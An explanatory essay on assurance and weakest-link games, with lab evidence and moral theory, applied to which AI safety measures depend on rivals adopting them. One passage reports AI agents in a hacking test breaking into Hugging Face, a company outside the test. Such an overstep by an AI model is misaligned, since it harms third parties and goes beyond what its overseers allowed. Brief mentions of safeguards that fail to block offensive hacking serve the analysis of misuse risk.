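The global-games argument gives a much less pessimistic answer for larger groups because it assumes that the others' choices are linked. If the true cost is low, all the estimates tend to be low. But the argument holds only if the players can follow a long chain of reasoning and expect the others to follow it too. If a trusted surveyor announced the exact cost to all five owners at once, that chain of reasoning could not begin, and both original equilibria would be possible again.

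### Doubt about how many contributions are enough

Doubt about the requirement can raise or lower an actor's chance of being pivotal, and McBride works out how this changes the equilibrium. Suppose *C* members contribute and each expects that. A contributor is then pivotal only if the requirement is exactly *C*, so she will keep contributing if the chance of that is at least *c*/*b*.

For a group of five, the following table gives the number of contributors in the best equilibrium without randomising. McBride uses these three ranges.

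| Contributions required | Cost is 15% of the benefit | Cost is 30% | Cost is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3 or 4, equally likely | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, equally likely | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A wider range of possible requirements makes each one less likely, which weakens each person's reason to contribute. But it also includes higher requirements, so more people contribute if that weaker reason is still strong enough.

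Each landowner's repair costs 50% of the benefit that owner gets if the dyke is made safe. If the five owners know that the dyke needs five repairs, all of them repairing is an equilibrium. If an engineer then tells them that three, four or five repairs are equally likely to be enough, the dyke is at least as safe as they had thought, but each repair now has at most a 1/3 chance of being decisive. Self-interested owners need a chance of at least 1/2, so they stop repairing. Impartial owners count the benefit to all five and need a chance of only 1/10, so they can all keep repairing.

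### Weakest-link games in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on this problem are in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Over several rounds, each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and was paid based on their own number and the lowest number in the group.

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used the same game with every payment 40 cents lower. Each player got 90 cents if everyone chose 7 and 30 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 lost 30 cents. Raising your own number by one cost you 10 cents, and raising the group's lowest number by one earned each player 20 cents. The ratio of benefit to cost was therefore 2, as it is for the landowners.

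In all seven of van Huyck and colleagues' groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest number was 1 in every round after the third. But 12 of their 14 fixed pairs reached 7. Weber combined these results with those of later studies and compared the lowest choice in the fifth round:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
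| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

With a ratio of 2, a pair is exactly at the threshold of the global-games condition, and any larger group fails it. The results fit this quite well, although nearly a fifth of the groups of three reached 7.

A large group needs almost perfectly reliable members, and after one bad round even willing members have a reason to choose lower numbers. Crawford's (1991) *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* likewise attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, the players' doubt about what the others would choose.

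Weber notes that talking helps small groups coordinate but that large groups struggle to coordinate even when they can talk. A few experimenters have improved the results of groups of seven or eight by changing the incentives.

### Yes-or-no choices in groups of four

Spiller and Bolle's experiments are closer to the landowners' problem, because each player either contributed or did not. Each session had eight students, and a computer split them into two new groups of four every round. The good required one, two, three or four contributions, and the students played eight rounds with each requirement. After each round they learned how many people in their group had contributed, but not who.

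When the good required all four contributions, Spiller and Bolle calculated that risk dominance and the global-games argument both predict no contributions at all. The students contributed most of the time:

| Benefit divided by cost | How often players of each type contributed | Chance that all four contribute, if they decide independently |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 for everyone | 74–81% | 36% |
| 3.3 to 4.4, depending on the player | 93–100% | 83% |
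| 2.5 to 10, depending on the player | 88–98% | 75% |

The last column is calculated from the average rates, not counted from successful groups. At 36%, a group would fail about two times out of three, so a group can still be likely to fail when contribution rates are high.

The equilibrium in which everyone decides at random whether to contribute matches the students' behavior poorly. It implies that players with ratios of 3.3 to 4.4 contribute between 56% and 74% of the time, but each of the four types contributed at least 93% of the time. It also implies that people contribute less often when the good is more valuable, but the students contributed more often.

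Players also contributed more when the good required more contributors. With a ratio of 2.5, they contributed about 36% of the time if one contribution was enough and about 77% of the time if all four were needed. Spiller and Bolle conclude that the wish to meet a higher requirement was apparently stronger than the fear of a wasted contribution. In the games that needed everyone, students who faced this requirement later in a session contributed more than those who faced it early.

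Individual students differed widely from these averages. Across the games, about 26% contributed in all eight rounds with a given requirement, and about 14% contributed in none. Spiller and Bolle therefore reject every theory in which players with the same costs and benefits behave alike. The average rate is a poor guide for someone who needs three particular partners if one of them is in the 14%.

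Other experiments have had less encouraging results. Spiller and Bolle cite one by Feltovich and Grossman in which groups of two to seven people played a stag hunt without being able to communicate. Only 37% to 45% of players contributed, whatever the size of the group. If seven people each independently contribute 45% of the time, all seven contribute in fewer than one round in 250.

### Do people act on the chance of being pivotal?

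McBride tested his own theory in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (2010). In each round, a computer formed new groups of five and gave every student one token to keep or contribute. The public good was worth three or six tokens to each member. The students knew either that it required exactly three contributions or only that the number required fell within a range. Before deciding, each student estimated how likely it was that none, one, two, three or all four of the others would contribute, and earned extra money for accurate estimates.

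Average contributions moved in the predicted direction, but only slightly. When the good was worth three tokens, widening the range from exactly 3 to anything from 1 to 5 should have cut the number of contributors from three to zero. The average for the eighth round onward fell only from 2.67 to 2.30. When the good was worth six tokens, the same change should have raised the number from three to five, but the average rose only from 3.43 to 3.56. In three of the seven sessions in which the range changed partway through, contributions moved in the opposite direction from the prediction.

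The forecasts help to explain this. McBride used them to work out each student's estimate of the chance of being pivotal, and found that only 65% of decisions followed the break-even rule. Many students contributed when, under the rule, they should have kept their token. Still, students with higher estimates contributed more often. Under half of those with the lowest estimates contributed, compared with about three quarters of those with the highest.

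Their forecasts relied heavily on recent experience. About 75% of the time, a student's average forecast moved towards what the others had done in the previous round, even though the next group would contain different people. Similarly, Spiller and Bolle's students were more likely to contribute in a round if their contribution would have been decisive in the previous one.

### When are pledges worth believing?

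An actor who can't deduce what the others will do can ask them. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) studied how reliable such answers are. They put 500 students into groups of ten and gave each student ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, every member lost €15.

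Each student first proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw the pledges, but nobody had to keep them. The students then made their real contributions, and a computerised wheel picked the number of chips required from a range they knew in advance. Every range was centred on 150 chips.

| Chips required | Groups, out of ten, that were certain to avoid the loss | Students who contributed at least what they had pledged |
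|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, six groups were not certain to avoid the loss, but each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. No group avoided it with the wider range of 140 to 160.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a break between those two ranges, which follows from the break-even rule. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to the player who contributes it, so her net cost is €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers her chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to her. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75 to her, so a self-interested player keeps her money. The dividing line is a width of 15.8 chips. The reduction in risk from one more chip is worth ten times as much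 to the group as a whole, so impartial players would have kept contributing in all five versions.

The pledges were reliable when keeping them was in the students' own interest. In a questionnaire afterwards, most students with the narrow ranges said their pledges signalled what they meant to contribute, while most with the wide ranges said they had chosen theirs to get the others to contribute more. Others have good reason to discount pledges chosen for that purpose.

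Whether uncertainty reduces cooperation depends on what is uncertain. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperated just as well when they were unsure how bad the loss would be, but cooperated less when they were unsure where the threshold lay. Even so, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

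In the game, a group could succeed even if one student contributed nothing, because the other nine could contribute up to 180 chips, enough to meet a requirement of 150. With the dyke, the landowners can't cover for a missing neighbour in this way, so the 98% can't be read as a group's chance of success when a single broken pledge means failure. At that rate, all ten members of a group would keep their pledges about 82% of the time if they decided independently.

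Communication can also help people keep going after a poor start. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes another game about a shared risk, in which players had better results when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Those already inclined to cooperate were less likely to give up when the group fell behind, but committed free-riders ignored the messages.

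### Waiting to see, and starting small

If contributions are visible, an actor can wait for the others to go first. In the experiments that Bolle and Spiller review, groups did better when members chose one after another, and people contributed more often when they could see that their contribution was critical.

An actor can wait to see whether others contribute, but they may be waiting too. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models a group in which each member knows only her own cost of joining. Members can join in any period but cannot withdraw. A member who waits may benefit without joining, and she learns whether the group can reach its goal.

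When no one joins for a period, a member can't easily tell whether the others are waiting for the same reason she is or find the cost too high. Each such period makes her more pessimistic about their costs. If success requires more than one member, there is always some chance that people stop joining for good, even when enough members would gain from success after paying their own costs. In very large groups the outcome becomes all or nothing. If success requires any fixed share of the members, however small, the expected gain shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

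Weber tested a more promising way to use what people can see. Since pairs nearly always coordinate in the weakest-link game, he started with two players and slowly added others, usually one at a time, until there were 12. In nine sessions the newcomers had seen the lowest number from every earlier round, and everyone knew this. In three other sessions they had seen nothing. Five more groups started with all 12 players.

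The lowest number fell to 1 in all five groups that started large, and in all three groups with uninformed newcomers by the time they had eight members. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three were still at 7 when they reached full size, and two others held at 3 or more for at least two rounds. Three had already fallen to 1 by then. Growing slowly while newcomers watched made it much more likely that the number would stay high, but far from certain.

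Players followed bad precedents as readily as good ones. In one session the lowest number had dropped by one as the group grew, and several players came to expect this and lowered their choices in advance. In another experiment, Weber let a "manager" decide how fast to add people. All four managers added people too fast at first, and the lowest number fell. Two of them started again more slowly and got groups of 12 to coordinate on 6 and 7.

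### From students to a handful of large firms

Suppose five AI developers could adopt a safety measure that works only if all of them do. In Spiller and Bolle's three sets of games, players contributed at average rates of about 77% to about 95%. If each of a developer's four rivals adopted the measure at rates in that range, and decided independently, the chance that all four adopt would be between about 36% and 83%. With the landowners' costs and benefits, an impartial developer needs only a 10% chance that all four adopt, so it should invest anywhere in that range. A self-interested developer needs a 50% chance, so it should invest only if its rivals' rates are towards the upper end.

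Those rates are unreliable forecasts for companies, because the students were playing for cents in rounds they could repeat, while a company's decision passes through managers, boards and investors. The direction of the effects carries over better. Coordination is easier in a group of three or four than in one of fifteen. It is also easier when the benefit is several times the cost, when everyone knows exactly what success requires, and when each member can see what the others have done. A small group of developers has the first of these advantages but may lack the others, particularly if nobody knows how many of them must adopt a measure before it works.

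Unlike the students, firms know who their rivals are, can talk to them for months, and have reputations to lose. Most of the experimenters deliberately removed all these conditions, so the results may understate what a few firms could achieve.

However, the experiments left out competition for customers, which could matter more than any of these. A company may gain customers when a rival spends time and money on safety, whereas a student who kept her token gained nothing when others wasted theirs. If that gain is large enough, a company prefers to hold back even when it is sure that everyone else will adopt, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma instead of an assurance game. The students also knew one another's payoffs and saw an accurate count of contributions after each round, whereas a developer may have to take a rival's word for what it has adopted.

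A developer should estimate how likely each rival is to adopt the measure, rather than apply an average to all of them. It should first establish whether the rival would want to adopt the measure if all the others did. If not, Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that the rival's non-binding pledge is weak evidence that it will adopt. If so, the remaining doubt is about what the rival expects the others to do, and its pledge and past conduct both become useful evidence.

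The least willing rival deserves the most attention. In Spiller and Bolle's games with the most unequal costs, when the good required everyone to contribute, players with the highest costs contributed 88% of the time and those with the lowest costs 98%. The differences could be far wider among companies. If three rivals are each 95% likely to adopt and the fourth is 40% likely, the chance that all four adopt is about 34%. Even if the first three were certain to adopt, the chance would rise only to 40%.

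## Should one contribute because everyone ought to, even when the odds are poor?

An owner who has estimated that the odds are poor may still feel that he ought to repair his stretch of the dyke, because all five owners ought to repair theirs. If everyone acted on that feeling, the dyke would hold. Harsanyi tries to turn this thought into an argument in his case for rule utilitarianism.

### Harsanyi's case for rule utilitarianism

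Act utilitarians and rule utilitarians both want the greatest total welfare. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi traces their disagreement to what each takes as fixed. An act utilitarian takes everyone else's conduct as fixed and chooses the act that would do the most good. A rule utilitarian takes as fixed only the conduct of people who are not rule utilitarians, and follows the strategy that would do the most good if all rule utilitarians followed it. Harsanyi later described rule utilitarians as choosing between whole moral codes rather than single acts.

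If all five landowners are act utilitarians and expect too little of one another, nobody repairs, and nobody has miscalculated.

Now suppose all five are rule utilitarians and know it. They must all follow the same strategy, so they compare only two options. The group gains 5 if everyone repairs and 0 if nobody does. They all repair, without guessing what the others will do or agreeing on a plan first.

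Harsanyi called this the coordination effect, but he thought the main advantage of rule utilitarianism was its effect on what people can expect of one another. An act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever breaking it does slightly more good, counting only the small damage that one broken promise does to trust. A rule utilitarian considers what would happen to trust if everyone knew that people break promises in such cases.

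The coordination effect depends heavily on the owners knowing that they are all rule utilitarians. In Harsanyi's example they know this by assumption. A real owner would have to guess, and the sea would come in if he were wrong about even one neighbour.

Requiring everyone to follow the same strategy can also be wasteful. In Harsanyi's example of a majority vote, all 1,000 supporters go to the polls, although 801 would be enough to defeat the 800 opponents.

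### Can act utilitarians do as well?

Schwarz showed in *Consequentialism and voting* that act utilitarians who calculate correctly often vote too. But they can also settle on a bad equilibrium. Arif suggested in his comments that if they all happened to vote the first time, Harsanyi could call that luck, which rule utilitarians don't need.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, had already reduced the problem to two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other. The table gives the total value of each outcome.

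| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each has done the best he can given what the other did. Both have followed act utilitarianism perfectly, but the result is 6 instead of 10. They would also have followed it if both had pushed, so act utilitarianism allows the best outcome but doesn't guarantee it.

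In defending act utilitarianism, the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that two rational people of goodwill would find the best outcome because they are on the same side. Regan agrees that both should obviously push. But he points out that Mackie is relying on common sense, since nothing in act utilitarianism counts against both people leaving their buttons alone.

Peter Singer and others have suggested that each contributor should count a share of the whole benefit instead of the difference his own contribution makes. An owner could then count his share of the benefit of a sound dyke as a reason to repair. Regan tests this idea on a group of 100 people who receive a benefit if at least 60 take part. Anyone who stays out can do 1 unit of good elsewhere.

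Deciding whether to contribute by counting each person's share of the benefit can give the wrong answer. If the benefit is worth 110 units and 99 people are already taking part, the last person's share would be 1.1, so by this reasoning he should join even though his help is useless. If the benefit is worth 50 units and 59 people are taking part, the next person's share would be only about 0.83, so he should stay out even though his joining would secure all 50 units.

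In *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*, Bailey (1997) accepts that the principle of utility can't usefully guide a person who knows nothing about what others are likely to do. He relies instead on institutions, which he regards as equilibria in complex games. For example, a board that assigns each owner a stretch of dyke gives him a definite duty, and utilitarians can then ask which institutions do the most good. But an owner without a working dyke board still has to decide whether to repair.

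### What if some people do not follow the rule?

Rule utilitarianism faces the partial-compliance objection. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) notes that theories of this kind fail when only one person follows them. That person's effort may be wasted, as a lone owner's repair would be, or it may do harm. If Whiff pushes because everyone ought to push, and Poof does not, Whiff's push lowers the total from 6 to 0.

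Some have defended strict obedience to the rule anyway, including George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*).

A more natural response is to add a condition, such as "push if the other person pushes, and otherwise don't". Regan shows that this fails because, if neither person pushes, both have obeyed the rule and still end up with the 6 that act utilitarians might get.

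He also finds a problem with how rule utilitarians choose between rules. Suppose Poof's instruction is to push whatever happens, and Whiff's is either the same or to push only if Poof does. If both obey, both push, and the result is 10 under either version of Whiff's instruction. The two versions differ only when Poof disobeys, so rule utilitarians can't choose between them by comparing what would happen if everyone obeyed.

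This objection matters for one of Harsanyi's own versions of rule utilitarianism. According to Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, Harsanyi argued in 1992 that the best moral code is the one that would produce the most welfare if everybody conformed to it. People choose the code together and then pursue their own interests within it. The objection applies less to the earlier essay, because a rule utilitarian there takes the conduct of everyone outside the group as given.

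The philosopher Brad Hooker judges a code by what would happen if about 90% of people accepted it. This is more realistic than assuming everyone accepts it, but it can remove the reason to contribute. If 90% of Harsanyi's 1,000 voters turned out for a measure that needs every vote, they would spend 900 units and almost certainly get nothing, so a rule requiring them to vote would fail Hooker's test.

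Regan proves that a theory that only specifies which acts to perform can't guarantee both that each person does the best he can, given what others do, and that the group does its best. Suppose that anyone who follows some theory does the best he can, given what others do. When Poof doesn't push, Whiff can follow the theory only by not pushing, and vice versa. So if neither pushes, both have followed the theory but missed the best outcome.

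### Cooperating with whoever is willing

Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, has requirements about attitudes and beliefs as well as acts. Each person should be ready to take part in a joint effort and should find out who else is willing and able. They should then work out the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave, and do their part.

If Whiff and Poof both follow this theory, they will both push their buttons. Each will recognise the other as a willing partner, and the best plan for two willing partners is for both to push. If neither pushes, at least one of them was unwilling to cooperate, misjudged the other or failed to do his part.

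The economist Roy Harrod had suggested something similar in 1936. When a useful practice is not widely followed, he wrote, a conscientious person should ask whether it would still do enough good if only conscientious people followed it. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed this as circular or self-contradictory. The worry is that whether Whiff counts as a cooperator depends partly on whether he recognises Poof as one, and vice versa.

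Regan answers that cooperators must understand the situation, know that the others are willing and understand it too, and have no false beliefs at higher levels, about what the others believe about each other. They don't need an endless series of such beliefs, but one false belief can be enough to stop them. If Poof wants to cooperate but wrongly thinks that Whiff is selfish, he doesn't push his button, and Whiff's best response is not to push his either.

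Regan's guarantee is impressive, but it covers only people who have identified their partners correctly. A landowner who is unsure about his neighbours can't qualify for it by trying harder. Regan acknowledges this and says his main concern is theory, not practice.

### What should we do?

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed a similar idea, which they call team reasoning, without tying it to utilitarianism. A team reasoner works out what the group should do and then does his part, rather than deciding what to do based on what the others will probably do.

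A standard illustration is the game Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Almost everyone thinks High is the obvious choice, but ordinary game theory can't explain why, because Low is the best reply to a player who chooses Low. A team reasoner chooses High because the two players do best together when both choose it.

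People can reason as a team without caring about everyone's welfare equally. The landowners could do so simply because they all want dry land. Bacharach thought people tend to see themselves as a team when they notice they can get what they want only by acting together. Sugden put more weight on assurance. In his view, a member has reason to do his part only if he has grounds to believe the others are reasoning the same way.

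Bacharach also allowed for members who fail to think as a team. Suppose each of the five owners thinks as a team member with probability *w*, and otherwise does not repair. If all the team reasoners repair, the group gains 10*w*<sup>5</sup> − 5*w* on average, which is positive only if *w* is above about 84%. If *w* is 70%, the group loses 1.8 units on average, so the team reasoners should not repair.

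An impartial owner who took the others' conduct as fixed would still repair at 70%, because he needs only 56%. Team reasoning requires better odds here than act utilitarianism does, even though it may seem like a way to get people to contribute against the odds.

### People who reason alike

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named another argument for cooperating "superrationality". If the five owners are equally rational and have the same information, they should all reach the same conclusion, so either all of them will repair or none will. It is better if all of them repair, so each owner should repair.

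Hofstadter applied this argument even to the prisoner's dilemma. He put a version of that game to 20 friends, and 14 of them chose not to cooperate, so intelligent people evidently don't all reason as he did.

Critics also object that one person's choice doesn't cause anyone else's. Evidential decision theory still supports the argument, because it evaluates an act by what a person should expect to happen on learning that he has done it. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, gives a similar result. Under this theory, people who follow the same reasoning should each choose as though deciding what that reasoning leads all of them to do.

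The dispute matters less for the dyke than for the prisoner's dilemma. An owner who believes that his choice has no influence on his neighbours can still infer from his own inclination to repair that they are probably inclined to repair too, if they are like him. Once he is confident of that, repairing is best for him on any of these theories.

The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose an impartial owner thinks there is some chance that the other four will decide as he does, and that otherwise none of them will repair. If he accepts Hofstadter's argument, he should repair when that chance is above 1/6. This is higher than his usual 1/10 because he now counts the cost of their four repairs as part of the cost of his own decision.

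Reasoning alike is less useful when the best plan requires people to act differently. If the dyke needs only four sound stretches, the group gains 6 when exactly four owners repair and 5 when all five do. Five identical reasoners have no way to pick the one who doesn't repair. Each could repair with a probability of about 97%, but that raises the group's average gain only from 5 to 5.07.

### When one owner is known to refuse

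Suppose four of the landowners are willing and impartial, and everyone knows that the fifth will not repair. The totals below include his benefit.

| View | The dyke needs all five stretches | The dyke needs any four |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Nobody repairs | Four repairs and no repairs are both possible |
| Strict rule that everyone repairs | Four repair, and the group loses 4 | Four repair, and the group gains 6 |
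| Harsanyi's earlier rule utilitarianism | Nobody repairs | Four repair, and the group gains 6 |
| Co-operative utilitarianism | Nobody repairs | Four repair, and the group gains 6 |
| Team reasoning | Nobody repairs | Four repair, and the group gains 6 |
| Superrationality | Nobody repairs | Four repair, and the group gains 6 |

When the dyke needs all five stretches repaired and one owner refuses, only the strict rule leads any of the other four to make a useless repair. Harsanyi's rule utilitarians take the refuser's conduct as given, because he isn't one of them. Regan's cooperators leave him out and make the best plan for the remaining four, and a team made up of those four does the same. For Hofstadter, the refusal shows that the fifth owner doesn't reason like the others.

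The partial-compliance objection therefore defeats the strict rule but does little damage to the rest. Regan sees almost no reason to act as if an uncooperative partner were cooperating, except perhaps that the example might persuade him to cooperate in future. He quotes the philosopher Colin Strang on a lifeboat that takes two people to launch. A lone volunteer can only offer to help and stand ready, and nobody could fairly expect more of him.

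When any four stretches are enough, the refuser free-rides, gaining 2 while each of the others gains 1. That may seem unfair, but the four still do better by repairing than by letting the sea in to punish him. Act utilitarians might fail to repair, because if none of the four expects the others to do so, each is right to stay at home.

Often the fifth owner will probably refuse to repair, but might not. Suppose the dyke needs all five stretches, the four willing owners can rely on one another, and there is a 25% chance that the fifth will repair whatever the others do. Four repairs cost 4 and bring an average benefit of only 2.5, so on Regan's theory the four should not repair unless the chance rises above 40%. But if they are act utilitarians and each expects the other three to repair, each will repair too, because one more repair costs 1 and adds an average benefit of 2.5. They are then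 stuck in a bad plan, as Harsanyi's voters could be, and the group loses 1.5 on average.

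## Which AI safety measures depend on adoption by rivals?

AI safety measures are rarely useless without adoption by rivals, but they vary widely in how much they depend on it. A developer that stops its own AI systems from breaking into other people's computers does some good whatever its rivals do, whereas refusing to help a criminal does much less good if he can get the same help from another company. Measures also differ in how much the developer itself gains from them.

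| Measure | How contributions combine | What one adopter achieves alone | What it gains privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and containment of its own systems | Close to the sum | Fewer accidents of its own | Reliable products, fewer lawsuits and interruptions |
| Published safety research | Best shot | Possibly a solution for everyone | Reputation, recruits, better products |
| Security of model weights | Between the sum and the weakest link | Little, if thieves have an easier target that is just as good | Protection of an expensive asset |
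| Safeguards against misuse | Close to the weakest link among comparable models | Fewer casual misusers, and a delay for the rest | Less liability and bad publicity |
| Shared evaluation standards | Threshold | Little until enough others run the same tests | Credibility with buyers |
| Pacing | Close to the weakest link among the leaders | A delay no longer than its lead | Time to fix its own products |

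### Two views of AI safety

One view is that AI safety is a global public good that benefits everyone. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that companies may provide too little of it, because each pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits. Their report, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and several partners, sorts safety work by what amount to Hirshleifer's three rules. Developing common ways to assess AI systems depends on the sum of many parties' contributions. Basic safety and monitoring are a weakest-link good, because unsafe development in one country could endanger all the others. Research breakthroughs are a best-shot good.

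AI Impacts (2016) made similar distinctions using economist Scott Barrett's five types of global public good. It compared technical work on making a very powerful AI safe to asteroid defence, which one country can provide for everybody. It compared keeping countries from seizing the benefits of such an AI for themselves to nuclear non-proliferation, which Barrett classes as "mutual restraint". The essay assumed that governments would lead AI development, so its conclusions don't transfer directly to companies.

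The opposing view is that safety partly pays for itself. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, summarised the case from the economics of product safety. Customers pay more for safer products, accidents damage a company's reputation, and courts and regulators punish carelessness. If buyers could judge safety accurately and companies bore the full cost of any harm, companies would invest the right amount without any agreement. Blomquist and colleagues accept part of this, warning that an international agreement on something a company can do effectively by itself could waste time and resources.

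Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, nevertheless thought these incentives were weaker in AI than in most industries. Buyers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, just as a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. And a company can't pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount.

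Drug companies also compete to reach the market first, yet they rarely skimp on safety to do it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, attribute this to regulators who reject poorly tested drugs, the threat of enormous lawsuits, and patients and doctors who prefer proven medicines. They judged in September 2025 that AI developers faced few such pressures. Legal liability doesn't always deter companies from selling unsafe products. In their account, Ford knew that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in a collision, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept making the car.

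A developer can therefore expect some private return from safety, though often less than the cost. The size of that return, and how much it depends on rivals adopting the same measure, vary from one measure to the next.

### Alignment and containment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developer intends. Containment limits the damage the system can do if it doesn't.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and was not part of the test. Better containment at OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face even if every rival developer had been careless, and no safety measure at a rival could have done so. A developer also has its own reasons to prevent such failures, which can lead to lawsuits, a worse reputation and stricter regulation.

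Alignment also benefits the company that invests in it, because a badly misaligned model is a bad product. Grey and Segerie describe an accident at OpenAI during work on GPT-2, an early language model. Someone reversed a sign in the code that rewarded the model, and the model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible. OpenAI had good reason to fix that regardless of what its competitors did.

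One developer's precautions reduce the risk of catastrophe even if its rivals take none, although the weakest-link view is right that a sufficiently large accident at any developer would harm everyone. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and good containment cuts that to 1%. If only one of them adopts it, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 59% to 65%. If the other four have already adopted it, the fifth raises the chance from 86% to 95%. One developer's containment therefore raises the chance about two thirds as much alone as it does when everyone else has it.

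In general, a developer's precaution is worth the reduction in its own risk multiplied by the chance that nobody else causes a catastrophe. Containment therefore becomes a weakest-link good, where the least careful developer determines everyone's safety, only if careless developers are almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

### Security of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission or supervision. Barrett's table, which AI Impacts reproduces, lists securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link good. Securing weights is similar because a thief needs only one source.

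The arithmetic for accidents also applies to theft, but with a determined thief the numbers can be far worse. Suppose he tries to steal a model from each of the five developers, with an 80% chance of success against one with poor security and a 10% chance against one with good security. If nobody has good security, he is 99.97% likely to get at least one model. One developer's improvement lowers that by only about a tenth of a percentage point, to 99.86%. When four already have good security, the fifth developer's improvement lowers his chance by 46 points, from 87% to 41%.

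This assumes that all five models are equally useful to the thief. If one developer is well ahead, a thief who wants abilities that only its model has must steal from that developer, so its security is valuable even if its rivals don't protect their models. This remains true until a less careful developer has an equally good model.

Developers also have a strong incentive of their own to invest in security, because a competitor that stole a leading model's weights would get an expensive product without paying to train it. A developer has less reason to pay for protection against thieves who would harm other people but not its business, so it will tend to invest less in security than would be best for everyone.

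### Safeguards against misuse

A company that offers its model over the internet can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban offenders, but a user it blocks can turn to another model. A determined attacker looks for the least protected model that is good enough for his purpose, so how well the others are protected makes little difference to him.

Suppose five developers have comparable models, each attracts a fifth of all would-be misusers, and any safeguards they adopt always work. Half of these people give up when a model refuses them, while the other half keep trying models until one complies. If one developer adopts safeguards, 10% of all misuse is stopped, and if four do, 40% is stopped. If all five do, the persistent half can't find a model that complies, so 100% is stopped.

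The last unprotected model may be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Once it is downloaded, its developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. Closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, are usually more capable, so the value of their safeguards depends on how far behind the open-weight models are.

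Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, as measured by an index that combines many tests of ability. Its earlier estimate was three months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, where misuse is a concern. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model it tested in mid-2026 was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 roughly matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on a long simulated attack. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

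It isn't clear that open-weight models' lag in hacking is still shrinking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind in October 2026. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the difference between their figures may not reflect a trend. AISI also cautions that its results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

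All these estimates could be too low. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, though it acknowledges that its data are imperfect. It also notes that the service hosting an open-weight model can make the model perform worse than it should, which would exaggerate the lag.

Safeguards on the leading closed models therefore delay misuse, probably by several months for hacking. AISI calls this "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Only the few developers with comparable closed models need to adopt safeguards to create this delay, and a developer that is ahead of all the rest can create it alone.

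Open-weight models may do little to prevent misuse once they catch up with the leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not block offensive hacking. Kimi K3 was still much less capable than the leading American models, which limited what an attacker could gain by switching to it.

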